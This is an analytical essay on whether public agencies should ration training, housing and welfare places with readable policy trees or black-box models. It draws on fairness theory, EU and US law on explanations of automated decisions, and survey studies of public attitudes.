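Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, proved that simplifying a rule can make it less fair, although supporters of readable rules often assume that simplicity and fairness go together. In their model, an agency ranks applicants by some value, such as the gain from training, and admits them from the top. Applicants belong to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. Two applicants with the same characteristics have the same value whichever group they belong to, but the characteristics that go with high values are less common in D.

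In the following example there are 100 people in each group, and the gain depends on two facts.

| Finished school | Recent job | Gain in months | People in A | People in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6 | 40 | 10 |
| Yes | No | 2 | 30 | 20 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 20 | 30 |
| No | No | 0 | 10 | 40 |

Suppose the agency has 50 places and asks only about school. A hundred people qualify, who would gain an average of 4 months of work. A lottery among them gives group D about 15 places and adds 200 months of work in total. If the agency instead first admits the ten members of D who have both advantages, then draws lots among the other 90, group D gets about 19 places and the total rises to 211 months.

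The theorem generalises this. A rule is simple, in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's sense, if it sorts people into cells by fixing some characteristics and ignoring the rest, and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average value. If a simple rule puts people with different values in the same cell, another rule does at least as well on both the average value of those admitted and the share of places going to D, and strictly better on both for some number of places.

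Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that simplification gives an agency a reason to discriminate. Among people who finished school, members of group A gain 4.3 months on average and members of group D gain 3.3. An agency that knows only about school, and cares only about the total, would give all 50 places to group A and raise the total to 214 months. If it also asked about recent jobs, group membership would add no information. They compare this result with a field experiment by Agan and Starr, who found that racial gaps in job callbacks grew after American localities barred employers from asking applicants about criminal records.

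When an agency can ask very few questions, the most useful one can be about group membership. Suppose people benefit from a course if they have at least two of three relevant skills, and each member of A has each skill with a probability of 90%, compared with 10% for D. If the agency selects people by asking about one skill, 91% of those selected will benefit. If it instead selects members of A, 97% will, although group membership itself has no effect on whether someone benefits.

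The Flemish tree may use country of birth because one question about origin sums up language, work history, time in the country and probably much else that would otherwise take several questions. If so, the limit on depth is partly responsible for the most objectionable part of the rule. However, the depth-4 tree also uses country of birth in several of its branches, which counts against this explanation.

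### Does the theorem apply to policy trees?

Formally, it does, because each end group of a tree fixes some characteristics and leaves the others open. The proof also covers characteristics with many values, such as age. But several conditions limit what this means for an agency.

The improved rule in the proof uses group membership, either to move strong members of D up or to move weak members of A down. An agency that may not ask about the group can't use this rule. In the example, a rule that asks about both school and recent jobs but ignores the group gives D only 10 of the 50 places, fewer than the 15 it gets from a rule that asks only about school. When the agency is banned from using the trait, the simpler rule can therefore be more equal.

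The improvement may also be tiny, and it may not occur at the agency's number of places. With 100 places, selecting people by the question about school admits the 100 who gain most, so no rule achieves a higher total. Designers of policy trees try to match their end groups to the number of places, and the theorem guarantees least in that case.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan have in mind hiring, lending and college admission, where poorer applicants tend to score lower. In Flanders, if people are scored by their gain from training, immigrants score higher. They are then the advantaged group in the theorem, which concerns raising the native-born share of places. The same reversal happens when an agency ranks people by need. The theorem is still true, but it does not address the agency's worry about immigrants.

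The condition on disadvantage is also demanding, because the ratio of A to D must rise at every step up in value. A higher average for A is not enough. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example in which A has the higher average but D has more people at the very top. In that example, one simple rule cannot be improved in both efficiency and equity, and asking about group membership helps D.

Under the theorem, every extra place for D counts as an improvement, even when D already gets more than its share. By Bearth and colleagues' standard, a rule that gave its first ten places only to members of D would be very unfair. The two papers use "equity" and "fairness" for different goals, so an agency needs to decide which goal it wants before it cites either paper.

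The proof also assumes that the agency knows everyone's true value, but in practice it has only estimates, which become noisier as groups get finer. The Swiss results still fit the general idea. Without fairness adjustments, the black box led to more employment than the two trees and had a weaker association between group and programme, even after allowing for how the formula treats rules with many programmes. The trees with adjusted characteristics had an even weaker association, but they rely on sex and nationality to achieve it. The theorem is a good reason not to assume that a simple rule is fair, but it does not establish that any particular black box is fairer.

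### Correcting a rule that people can see

Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept that a readable rule is easier to audit and that more people may take part in writing one. Their theorem concerns what the best complex rule could achieve, but an agency still has to find that rule. The complex rule it buys may contain biases that nobody notices, whereas anyone who reads the Flemish tree can see the question about country of birth.

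The Swiss figures weaken this argument because deleting the question, the most obvious correction, left most of the association in place. Readers can see that a tree uses earnings, but not how far earnings separate Swiss men from foreign women. To find that out, an agency needs a table of results by group, as it would for a black box.

A readable tree has a clearer advantage once the agency has decided how to correct it. Anyone can look up the earnings limits for foreign women and Swiss men and argue about whether they should differ. An adjusted black box also treats people with identical records differently, but the difference is hidden. That may make a black box easier to introduce, but it seems to me a poor reason to prefer one, since the people affected would have no chance to object.

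An agency can also partly correct a rule. Bearth and colleagues mixed the original and adjusted characteristics in varying proportions. As they gave the adjusted characteristics more weight, the association fell and the months of work hardly changed. Where equal shares would reduce employment more, officials could use such a series of rules to choose how large a loss to accept.

### When places run short

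The number of places also affects how unequal a rule is. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways of rationing. Under strict ranking, an agency serves everyone in the top category before moving to the next, and draws lots in the category where places run out. Under weighted allocation, each category gets a fixed share of the places.

Suppose groups X and Y each have 500 people. The top category contains 80 people from X and 20 from Y, and everyone else is in the second category. The agency ranks people strictly by category.

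| Places | Share of X served | Share of Y served | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | 58% | 52% | 6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 16% | 4% | 12 | 4 |
| 50 | 8% | 2% | 6 | 4 |

With 50 places, members of X are four times as likely as members of Y to get one. The gap between the groups is the same as with 550 places, so an official who looks only at the gap would think both cases equally fair. Moon and Guha argue that applicants experience the ratio, which seems plausible, although they did not ask any applicants.

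Under their formula, once only the top category gets places, the ratio stays constant (at four in this example) however few places remain. Their statement that the ratio can become arbitrarily large as resources shrink is therefore too strong. The ratio has no upper limit only because a group may be almost or entirely absent from the top category.

If the agency instead gave half of the places to each category, the ratio would be about 1.7 whether it had 50 places or 200. With 50 places, however, the top category would get only 25, although the agency considers its members the most urgent cases.

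Moon and Guha applied both methods to Toronto shelter data from October 2024, assuming that the city gave families priority over single adults for housing. With housing for 5% of the shelter population, strict ranking would house 5.5% of refugee claimants and 4.4% of other people, making claimants 26% more likely to get a home. If families got 70% of the places and single adults 30%, claimants would be 13% more likely to get one. Neither rule uses refugee status. The difference arises because a larger share of refugee claimants than of other people were in families. The calculation covers a single round of allocation and does not measure how much each household would benefit, so it does not show which method is better.

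A policy tree with limited places works much like strict ranking. Under the Flemish tree, jobseekers over 28 who speak some Dutch always get a place if they were born in the Eastern EU and never get one if they were born in Belgium. If VDAB cut its places further, a newly learned tree might select an even smaller group by origin. The agency could reserve some places for a lottery among everyone else, and estimate from its own records how many fewer months jobseekers would work as a result.

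## The legal right to an explanation

A jobseeker who thinks an allocation rule treated them unfairly may take the agency to court, where legal requirements count for more than moral arguments for giving reasons. In the European Union, the main laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act, most of whose rules on public benefits do not apply yet. In the United States, claimants can rely on the constitutional right to due process. Courts would have to apply general requirements to policy trees, which the drafters of these laws did not have in mind.

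### When a computer makes the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Refusing someone a benefit would normally have such an effect. The article allows such decisions if a contract requires them, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and sets suitable safeguards. A benefits agency will usually need a law, whether it uses a tree or a black box. A parliament could write a depth-3 tree into the law word for word, but it could authorise a black box only in general terms.

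Keeping a caseworker involved does not necessarily exempt an agency from the EU's rules on solely automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case known as SCHUFA, the German credit agency of that name scored how likely a person was to repay a loan, and a lender decided whether to lend. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024), by the law firm Bristows, explains that the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), treated the score itself as an automated decision because the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court also read Article 22 as a ban in principle, which protects people even if they never invoke it.

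SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, but the same reasoning probably covers an agency whose caseworkers nearly always accept a model's recommendation. Austrian judges have faced this question over a system for scoring jobseekers. The reasoning applies equally to a black box and to a tree that runs on the agency's software. But if a caseworker reads the tree's questions off a printed card, no computer processes the claimant's data to reach the decision, so Article 22 may not apply. Claimants could then have the weakest right to an explanation under EU law when the rule is easiest to read, and they would depend on national rules about giving reasons.

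Article 22 also restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as data that reveal ethnic origin or health. To make such decisions, the agency needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Country of birth is not on the list of sensitive data, but a court might find that it reveals ethnic origin. The restriction would then apply to both the Flemish tree and the black boxes in the same study, though a claimant could much more easily notice the use of country of birth in the tree.

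The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that governments appeared to have dropped the change from their draft early in 2026.

### What the agency must tell the claimant

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person who faces an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for the logic, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain facts about her equal weight. The information it sent suggested that her credit was very good, although the check had rated her as not creditworthy.

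The judges held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. It must make clear which of the person's data it used, however complex its model is. For a score like CK's, a national court could find it enough for the company to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. Another part of Article 15 lets people see their data and check that they are correct, whatever model the agency uses.

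A policy tree easily passes this test if the agency writes out the questions and the claimant's answers in plain words. A diagram alone might not pass, because many of Bell and colleagues' participants misread one. A black box can pass too, because the agency can rerun the model with one fact changed and report the result. But the words "actually applied" seem to rule out an explanation taken from a second, simpler model that imitates the first, at least when the two disagree about the claimant. This gives Rudin's objection to such explanations some legal force. CK had received an account of the logic that did not fit her result.

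Dun & Bradstreet also argued that it could withhold details as trade secrets, and Austrian law generally denied access in such cases. The CJEU rejected a blanket exclusion. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data.

This second use of the procedure matters more for rationed benefits. Under a black-box ranking, a claimant's result depends on the scores of everyone else who applied. An expert in CK's case proposed giving her a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check whether the company had been consistent. A claimant refused under a tree needs such a list less, because the tree fixes in advance which groups get places. The exception is when the agency draws lots within a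 group.

### The AI Act's delayed rules

Apart from the uses it bans, the AI Act places its strictest duties on those it classes as high-risk. The law firm McCann FitzGerald notes in *Essential Services Spotlight* that high-risk uses include systems public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services. Housing and cash aid fit this description better than a training course. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat an employment agency's system for matching jobseekers to vacancies as high-risk, even though caseworkers use its output. The example does not mention training courses, but a model that decides who gets one could arguably fall under either the public assistance or the employment category.

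Article 86 of the Act gives people the right to an explanation when an agency bases a decision on a high-risk system and the decision significantly harms their interests. The agency must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the protections in Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even when the decision is not solely automated, so an agency cannot avoid it by having a caseworker approve the decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

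An agency could explain either kind of rule in these terms. A tree on a printed card may again fall outside the law, because the Act covers only machine-based systems. The Act comes closest to regulating the model itself in Article 13, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the agency to interpret their output. This is weaker than requiring an interpretable model, because an official may understand what a predicted gain of two months means, and how uncertain it is, without being able to follow how the model produced it.

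These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union postponed the classification of these uses as high-risk, and the main duties that follow from it, until 2 December 2027. The EU did not amend Article 86, but the right in that article applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably has no practical effect on benefits before then. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that the Commission reviewed the list of high-risk uses in May 2026 and saw no immediate need to change it.

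The amended Act sets a later deadline, 2 August 2030, in a paragraph about public authorities' high-risk systems that are already in use before the main rules apply. The law firm Cooley (2026) gives that date for all high-risk systems meant for public authorities, but the paragraph's scope suggests that an agency that introduced a black box in 2028 would probably have to comply at once. It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 against an older system before 2030.

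### Idaho's secret formula

In 2011 Idaho's health department told adults with developmental disabilities that it was reducing their Medicaid budgets for care at home. Their legal complaint, which Courthouse News reproduces, put some cuts at 42%. The ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group that represented the claimants, reports in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the department called the reasons for the cuts trade secrets and refused to disclose its formula.

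The formula turned out to be simple. An assessor filled in a form about the person's needs, and software added or subtracted an amount for each answer. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes one claimant whose calculation started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, along with adjustments for her other answers. The rule was interpretable, since anyone with the list of amounts could have worked out a budget by hand, but the department had not been transparent about it.

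The US Constitution bars a state from taking a person's property without due process, and a federal appeals court held in 2015 that the claimants had a property interest in their benefits. Judges decide how much process is due by weighing the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the cost to the government. The department's notices failed this test. Each came with a copy of the itemised calculation but did not say why the budget had fallen since the previous year, so recipients could not prepare a defence.

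In 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill ruled that the formula itself was unreliable enough to violate due process, and ordered the department to plan improvements and regular tests. The department had built the formula from only 733 of its 3,512 records, because most of the others contained errors or gaps. It knew that it should recalculate the formula every year but had not done so. Its own staff estimated that 10% to 15% of participants got budgets that were too low. When participants could still ask for a human review, reviewers raised 62% of the budgets they looked at. The error rate among all participants was presumably lower, since those who asked probably had more reason to complain.

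Disclosing the formula was not enough to make appeals work. Reviewers could raise a budget only to protect a person's "health and safety", which had no written definition, and they did not explain their refusals. Hearing officers could not change a budget at all. One care coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice. Winmill required written standards, a competent helper for each person who appealed, and access to the assessment booklet, which its publisher had wanted to keep confidential. In a settlement, the department also agreed to let participants and the public inspect and copy its methods. In 2023, according to the ACLU of Idaho, a federal judge refused to let the state keep a newer assessment procedure secret.

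A policy tree might not pass this kind of scrutiny. A judge who looked as closely as Winmill did would ask why the Flemish tree's main recommendation is based on so few past trainees. A black box could pass if the agency tested it regularly and gave claimants reasons they could contest. Jobseekers might struggle to bring such a case, however. The Idaho claimants were losing benefits they already had, whereas someone competing for a limited number of training places may have no property interest to protect.

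### One refusal, two letters

Suppose Elham, a 35-year-old born in Morocco, applies for short vocational training in Flanders. She speaks a little Dutch and has worked in Belgium for eleven of the last 24 months. An agency using the depth-3 Flemish tree could write:

> We cannot offer you a place. Our records show that you are 35, were born in Morocco and speak some Dutch. Under our rule, people over 28 who were born outside the Eastern EU get orientation training if they speak no Dutch, and otherwise get no programme. If you had been born in the Eastern EU, we would have offered you long vocational training.

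An agency using a black box that ranks people by predicted gain could send a different letter. It might include a breakdown of the prediction, like the SHAP charts in Bell and colleagues' studies. The figures here are illustrative:

> We cannot offer you a place. A computer model used 54 facts about you to estimate that the course would add 4.6 months to your time in work. We had places only for people with an estimate of 5.0 or more. The average estimate is 3.4. Your country of birth raised yours by 1.5 and your limited Dutch by 0.6. Your recent work in Belgium lowered it by 0.7, and all the other facts together lowered it by 0.2. If you had worked here for six months or less, we would have offered you a place.

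| What Elham may want to know | Letter from the tree | Letter from the black box |
|---|---|---|
| Are the facts about me right? | She can check all three | She can check the three named, and must request the other 51 |
| Does the refusal follow from them? | She can work it out by hand | Someone must run the model again |
| What if a fact is wrong? | She can see the effect herself | The letter covers one possible change |
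| Would the course help me? | The letter gives no answer | She gets an estimate that she cannot verify |
| Did the agency apply the same rule to others? | She can compare cases using the published tree | A court or authority must see the other scores |

The tree's letter gives Elham a strong ground for a discrimination claim, because it shows that she would have got a programme if she had been born elsewhere. To contest the refusal on its merits, she would also need to know that people born in Turkey or Morocco gain more than average from short training. She would find this only in the study behind the tree.

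She has less reason to object to the black box's letter on grounds of origin, since her country of birth counted in her favour. She is more likely to dispute the eleven months of work. If the agency had recorded two overlapping jobs as separate periods, she could ask for a correction and a new estimate.

The last sentence of the black box's explanation is more reliable than the breakdown. It comes from running the actual model with one fact changed, so it is true of the rule the agency applied. The breakdown depends on a method for dividing a prediction among many facts, and another method could give different numbers for the same person. The agency also chooses which change to report. A different age or occupation might also have got her a place, and an agency could leave that out to avoid an awkward argument.

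To defend its letter in court, the agency would have to keep the exact version of the model and the scores of everyone who applied at the time. Without them, nobody could check the 4.6 or the 5.0. To defend a decision made by the tree, the agency would need only the tree and Elham's file.

### Does the law require an interpretable model?

Neither the GDPR nor American due process requires an interpretable model. The CJEU said that a company need not disclose its full algorithm, and suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how different data would have changed the result, which is possible with a black-box model. In Idaho, an interpretable formula failed in court because the state had hidden it, built it from poor data and given people no reasons they could challenge. The law requires a usable explanation that is true of the decision the agency made.

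A lawyer could still argue that some black boxes fall short of the CJEU's standard. If no short account of a model is both accurate and intelligible, an agency cannot meet that standard, and the model's complexity is no excuse. The argument is stronger against an agency that can offer only an imitation of its model than against one that can rerun the model itself, although the CJEU left national judges to decide whether rerunning it is enough. The CJEU's case concerned a phone contract for €10 a month, and a court might demand more when an agency refuses someone housing.

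American judges could reach a similar point through the weighing test. A claimant might argue that a readable rule is a safeguard because it lets people catch errors that they would miss in a black box. The government would answer that jobseekers would work a few days less on average under such a rule. The judge would then have to weigh the lost work against the errors that claimants could catch, which no study has measured.

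## What people say in surveys and experiments

Cockx and colleagues suggest that society is more likely to accept a transparent rule, but they did not ask people about this. Other researchers have asked thousands of people about parts of the claim. On average, respondents wanted to be able to understand automated decisions, but they often cared more about accuracy, human involvement and who benefited.

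### Accuracy or an explanation?

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. They called an AI "explainable" if people could understand, in non-technical terms, how it reached its decisions. In the first study, 170 Americans read about 20 real uses of AI and rated how important it was that each one be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 4 out of 5 overall, 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising photos. People gave similar ratings whether the AI made the decision or only advised someone. Representative American and British samples each gave an average rating of about 3.7.

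In a study of 84 Americans, people considered explanations more important when the stakes were higher or resources were scarce. Participants saw four versions of each of five uses, including allocating vaccines and choosing whom to hire. High stakes raised the importance rating by 0.85 points, and scarcity raised it by 0.49.

These ratings did not require participants to give anything up, so the researchers asked 112 Americans to place a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but "not at all accurate". On average, people favoured accuracy, and more strongly when stakes were high or resources scarce. A representative sample of 1,344 Americans also favoured accuracy, but in both studies the average position was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle. In the larger study, where each person saw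 only one combination of stakes and scarcity, these conditions had little effect (0.06 and 0.03 standard deviations).

Scarcity made people want an explanation more, but it also made them slightly more willing to give one up. Both can be true because people who care more about a decision probably want it to be better in every way.

The slider presented a much harsher trade-off than the choice between a tree and a black box. Nobody wants a completely inaccurate allocation rule, however clear it is, whereas jobseekers would work about three fewer days over two and a half years under the Flemish tree than under the black box. Someone who put the slider on the accurate side could therefore still sensibly choose the tree. Nussberger and colleagues also concede that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more attractive. In allocation, it is hard even to say what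 a mistake is, because nobody observes individual effects.

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, gave people more time to think. They studied two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry, each with 18 members of the public who spent five days listening to experts and debating. The jurors chose between three systems: a fully explained one that was less accurate than a human expert, a partly explained random forest that was as accurate as the expert, and an unexplained deep learning system that was more accurate.

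| Scenario | Full explanation | Partial explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Dealing with offenders | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Kidneys are scarce, like many public benefits, yet almost every juror chose the system with no explanation for allocating them. One group compared a transplant to a lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". This comparison fits the patient who gets the kidney, but less obviously the one who does not. For job applications, jurors wanted explanations mainly so that rejected candidates could improve. This reason gives little support to the Flemish tree, since a refused jobseeker cannot change their age or country of birth. Jurors also thought that explanations would help people find bias, which is a better argument for a tree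 that uses origin.

The organisers had set the accuracy levels so that the explained system was always the least accurate. The jurors also heard from a kidney patient and a stroke charity worker in the medical scenarios, but from the systems' users in the other two, which may explain some of the difference. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), however, participants' views on most trade-offs did not differ significantly between decisions about insurance, jobs, mortgages and prison. The exceptions were two trade-offs between fairness and the privacy of the data used to train the model.

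### Claimants and everyone else

Most people in a general survey will never be refused benefits. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) compares the views of claimants and non-claimants in three studies of 3,249 people. The studies tested a trade-off between speed and errors, so they provide no direct evidence on how people view readable rules.

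In the first study, 987 Americans, a fifth of them welfare claimants, considered 36 versions of an AI that would handle welfare applications. A public servant would take eight weeks. The AI would be one to six weeks faster but make 5% to 30% more false rejections. Participants chose between the two on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI), answering either for themselves or as they imagined the other group (claimants or non-claimants) would.

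On average, people accepted 2.4 percentage points more false rejections for each week saved. Claimants were less willing than others to let the AI decide, by 5.9 points on the 100-point scale. The gap was widest, at about 13 points, when the AI was only slightly faster and slightly less accurate than a person. The phrase "5% more false rejections" is ambiguous. It could mean five more wrongful refusals in every hundred cases, as the researchers assume, or one-twentieth more than at present. The 2.4-point figure greatly overstates the extra errors accepted by participants who read it the second way.

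The researchers then surveyed 1,462 people in Britain, about half of whom were claiming Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. Participants accepted five percentage points more errors for each week saved. Claimants were again less willing, by 5.7 points, a modest gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Even when the AI was as fast and accurate as a public servant, the average answer was 45.4, slightly in favour of the public servant. Some participants learned that claimants could appeal to a person, and they believed this. It did not significantly change their answers, even though lawyers treat the chance to contest a decision as an important safeguard.

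Participants guessed the other group's answers, and the British participants earned three pence for each guess within five points of the true average. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI by 4.2 points. Non-claimants who had claimed benefits before or knew claimants did no better. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by only 0.9 points, which is not distinguishable from zero.

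Dong and colleagues conclude that claimants understand the rest of the public better than the public understands them. The American results support this less clearly. In the first study, non-claimants' guesses were off by 6.4 points and claimants' by 4.8. In the third, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programmes. Non-claimants misjudged how much claimants cared about speed by 8.2 points, and claimants misjudged non-claimants by 1.8. Claimants did worse on accuracy, with an error of 8.0 points against 4.9 for non-claimants.

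It is safer to conclude that officials cannot guess claimants' views from those of the public. In the third study, claimants cared nearly as much as others about wrongful refusals but only about half as much about speed, the usual selling point of automation. An average across all respondents would hide this difference.

### A person, a machine or both

A clerk can apply a policy tree by hand, so a tree might appeal to people who dislike decisions made by machines. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) measured this dislike among 1,598 Americans recruited online. Each person read about three decisions by the same decision-maker: where police should search people for weapons, which pupils a school should admit and where a refugee should live. They rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7 without learning the outcome.

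| Who decides | Policing | School | Refugees | All three | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A person who always checks the algorithm | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A person who usually follows the algorithm | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People thought the algorithm alone was the least fair, but its score was above the midpoint of 4 and only a quarter of a point below a person's. They did not expect it to be significantly less accurate than a person, so fear of errors does not explain the lower score. They preferred a person who always checks the algorithm, mainly, it seems, because they expected better decisions. In policing, they rated a person no higher than an algorithm.

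Participants saw no significant difference overall between a person working alone and one who usually follows the algorithm. European law has been stricter since the SCHUFA ruling. An agency whose caseworker approves almost everything the algorithm recommends could satisfy the public and still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The researchers deliberately told participants little about how the algorithm worked, because the public would rarely know this. The participants' ratings therefore apply to an unspecified "computer algorithm", which could be a tree or a black box. The sample was 63% male and unusually well educated.

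### Reasons for a refusal

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) examined whether giving reasons makes automated decisions seem fairer. Its 4,250 participants matched the German population aged 18 to 69 on age, gender and education. Each read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move to another reception centre, a mother who wanted a daycare place and a student applying for a master's course. Each decision came either from an official, who signed it, or from an automated system.

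The researchers varied the reasons given. For daycare, the letter refused a place and gave one of these five accounts:

- no reason at all;
- an empty statement that the office had followed the applicable regulations;
- a general rule, that places depend on capacity at the chosen centres and on care close to home;
- the general rule plus the cause of the refusal, that the chosen centres were full;
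- the general rule plus what would have changed the result, that the mother might have got a place if she had considered centres further away.

Participants rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the average compared with no reason, and how much lower automated decisions were still rated than human ones.

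| Reasons | Rise, human decision | Rise, automated decision | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.58 |
| Empty statement | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Rule and cause | 0.82 | 1.21 | 0.19 |
| Rule and what would have changed it | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |

Giving reasons about the individual case removed about two-thirds of the gap. The remaining difference was too small to distinguish from zero for the refugee and the student, but was 0.26 to 0.36 points for daycare.

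An agency gains more by telling people how its rule applied to them than by stating the rule, and it can do this with a black box too, as the letter to Elham showed. But the general rule in the experiment was much vaguer than a policy tree. Nobody could tell from it whether a given child would get a place, so the experiment does not show how people would react to a tree that decides every case.

For daycare, participants thought it fairer to be told why they were refused than what would have changed the decision. Perhaps they felt that a letter explaining what would have changed it blamed the mother for being too choosy. Such a letter might meet the CJEU's requirements but still annoy the recipient.

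Participants thought a human decision was fairer if the official merely mentioned the applicable regulations. In the student's case, they rated this empty statement as fairer than the general rule and about as fair as the individual reasons. An agency could therefore win acceptance with a statement that justifies nothing, so fairness ratings are a poor test of whether a rule is acceptable.

### Who gets the place

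People also judge a rule by whom it favours. In *Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate COVID-19 vaccinations?*, Lünich and Kieslich (2021) told 1,602 Germans that either people or an algorithm had prioritised either teachers or prisoners for vaccination. Respondents thought the decision less legitimate when it favoured the group they would have put second. This held whether people or an algorithm had decided, and however much respondents trusted the decision-maker.

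Publishing a tree might therefore make a rule less popular, because readers can see whom it favours, but that is a poor reason for a government to hide its priorities in a black-box model.

Secrecy can also hide simple mistakes. In December 2020 Stanford's medical centre used an algorithm to distribute its first Covid vaccines, and few frontline doctors got a dose. Officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", but Nussberger and colleagues note that it was a fairly simple formula written by hand. Lünich and Kieslich cite reports that the formula favoured the oldest and youngest staff and ignored contact with Covid patients. Frontline doctors could probably have pointed this out in minutes if they had seen the formula beforehand.

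The public doesn't agree on who should come first. In *Who Gets What, According to Whom?*, Hannan, Chen and Joseph (2021) had 747 people, mostly Americans, make ten choices each between two imaginary people who needed a service. Respondents considered a person's upbringing for affordable housing but not for Covid medication, and Democrats gave it more weight than Republicans did. Almost everyone ignored race when the description mentioned it, but racial bias still entered through criminal records, just as a variable in a policy tree can stand in for origin.

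### Working out what a policy values

Researchers can ask people what they value, rather than what they think of a model, and then check whether a policy reflects those values. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) develops a method for such a value audit. For example, a course might add one month of work for Ana and six for Bert. If an office cares only about months of work and gives Ana the only place, it must value a month of her work more than six times as highly as a month of Bert's. If both would gain equally, choosing Ana shows only that the office values her gain at least slightly more.

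The researchers applied this to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid cash to poor families. It ranked households with a proxy means test. The government had introduced it in 320 randomly chosen villages before 186 others, so the researchers could estimate how much different kinds of household gained. They then described the value of paying household i as

value = w(xᵢ) · ( b₁·Δconsumptionᵢ + b₂·Δsick daysᵢ + b₃·Δmissed schoolᵢ + 1 )

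Here w(xᵢ) is the weight the policy puts on a household with characteristics xᵢ, each Δ is the estimated effect of the payment on that household, and each b is the weight on that effect. The 1 is the value of paying a household regardless of these effects. Finally, they searched for the weights that made the programme's actual ranking of 7,767 households most likely.

Indigenous households ranked much higher than otherwise similar ones, but they also gained more from the money. Once the researchers allowed for this, the ranking was consistent with putting slightly less weight on Indigenous households than on the others.

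In 2023 the researchers also surveyed 429 residents of Mexico, using a series of choices to measure how much more they valued helping one household than another. The table shows the weight on each kind of household relative to an otherwise identical one. The Mexican government had changed the formula in 2003.

| Household | 1999 formula | 2003 formula | Residents in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
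| Income twice as high | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One more member | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Head finished middle school | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

Björkegren and colleagues describe the policy's values as similar to residents' preferences. That is fair for income, though the residents' figure is very uncertain. It is not fair for education, because the original formula gave a household half as much weight if its head had finished middle school, while residents hardly cared about this. Residents also put much more weight on children's health and schooling. Ranking households by residents' values would have given indigenous households far higher priority and raised average consumption by about 1.4%. Children would also have missed slightly less school and been ill slightly less often.

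The audit needs only a ranking and estimates of who gains, so an agency can use it on a black box as well as on a tree. It could help councillors debate what a rule is for without reading the rule. But the weights show only which values fit the ranking, and its designers may have held different ones. The designers of PROGRESA's test, for example, were trying to find the poor and didn't know who would gain most. The method also assumes that some characteristics, here the detailed mix of ages and sexes in a household, affect how much the household gains but not the weight the policy gives it.

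An audit of a short tree would need particular care. The Flemish tree gives orientation training to people who speak no Dutch, although they gain almost nothing from it. An auditor could infer that the agency cares about them more than about anyone else, but Cockx and colleagues gave everyone equal weight. The assignment results from limits on the tree's depth and on the number of training places.

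### What nobody has asked

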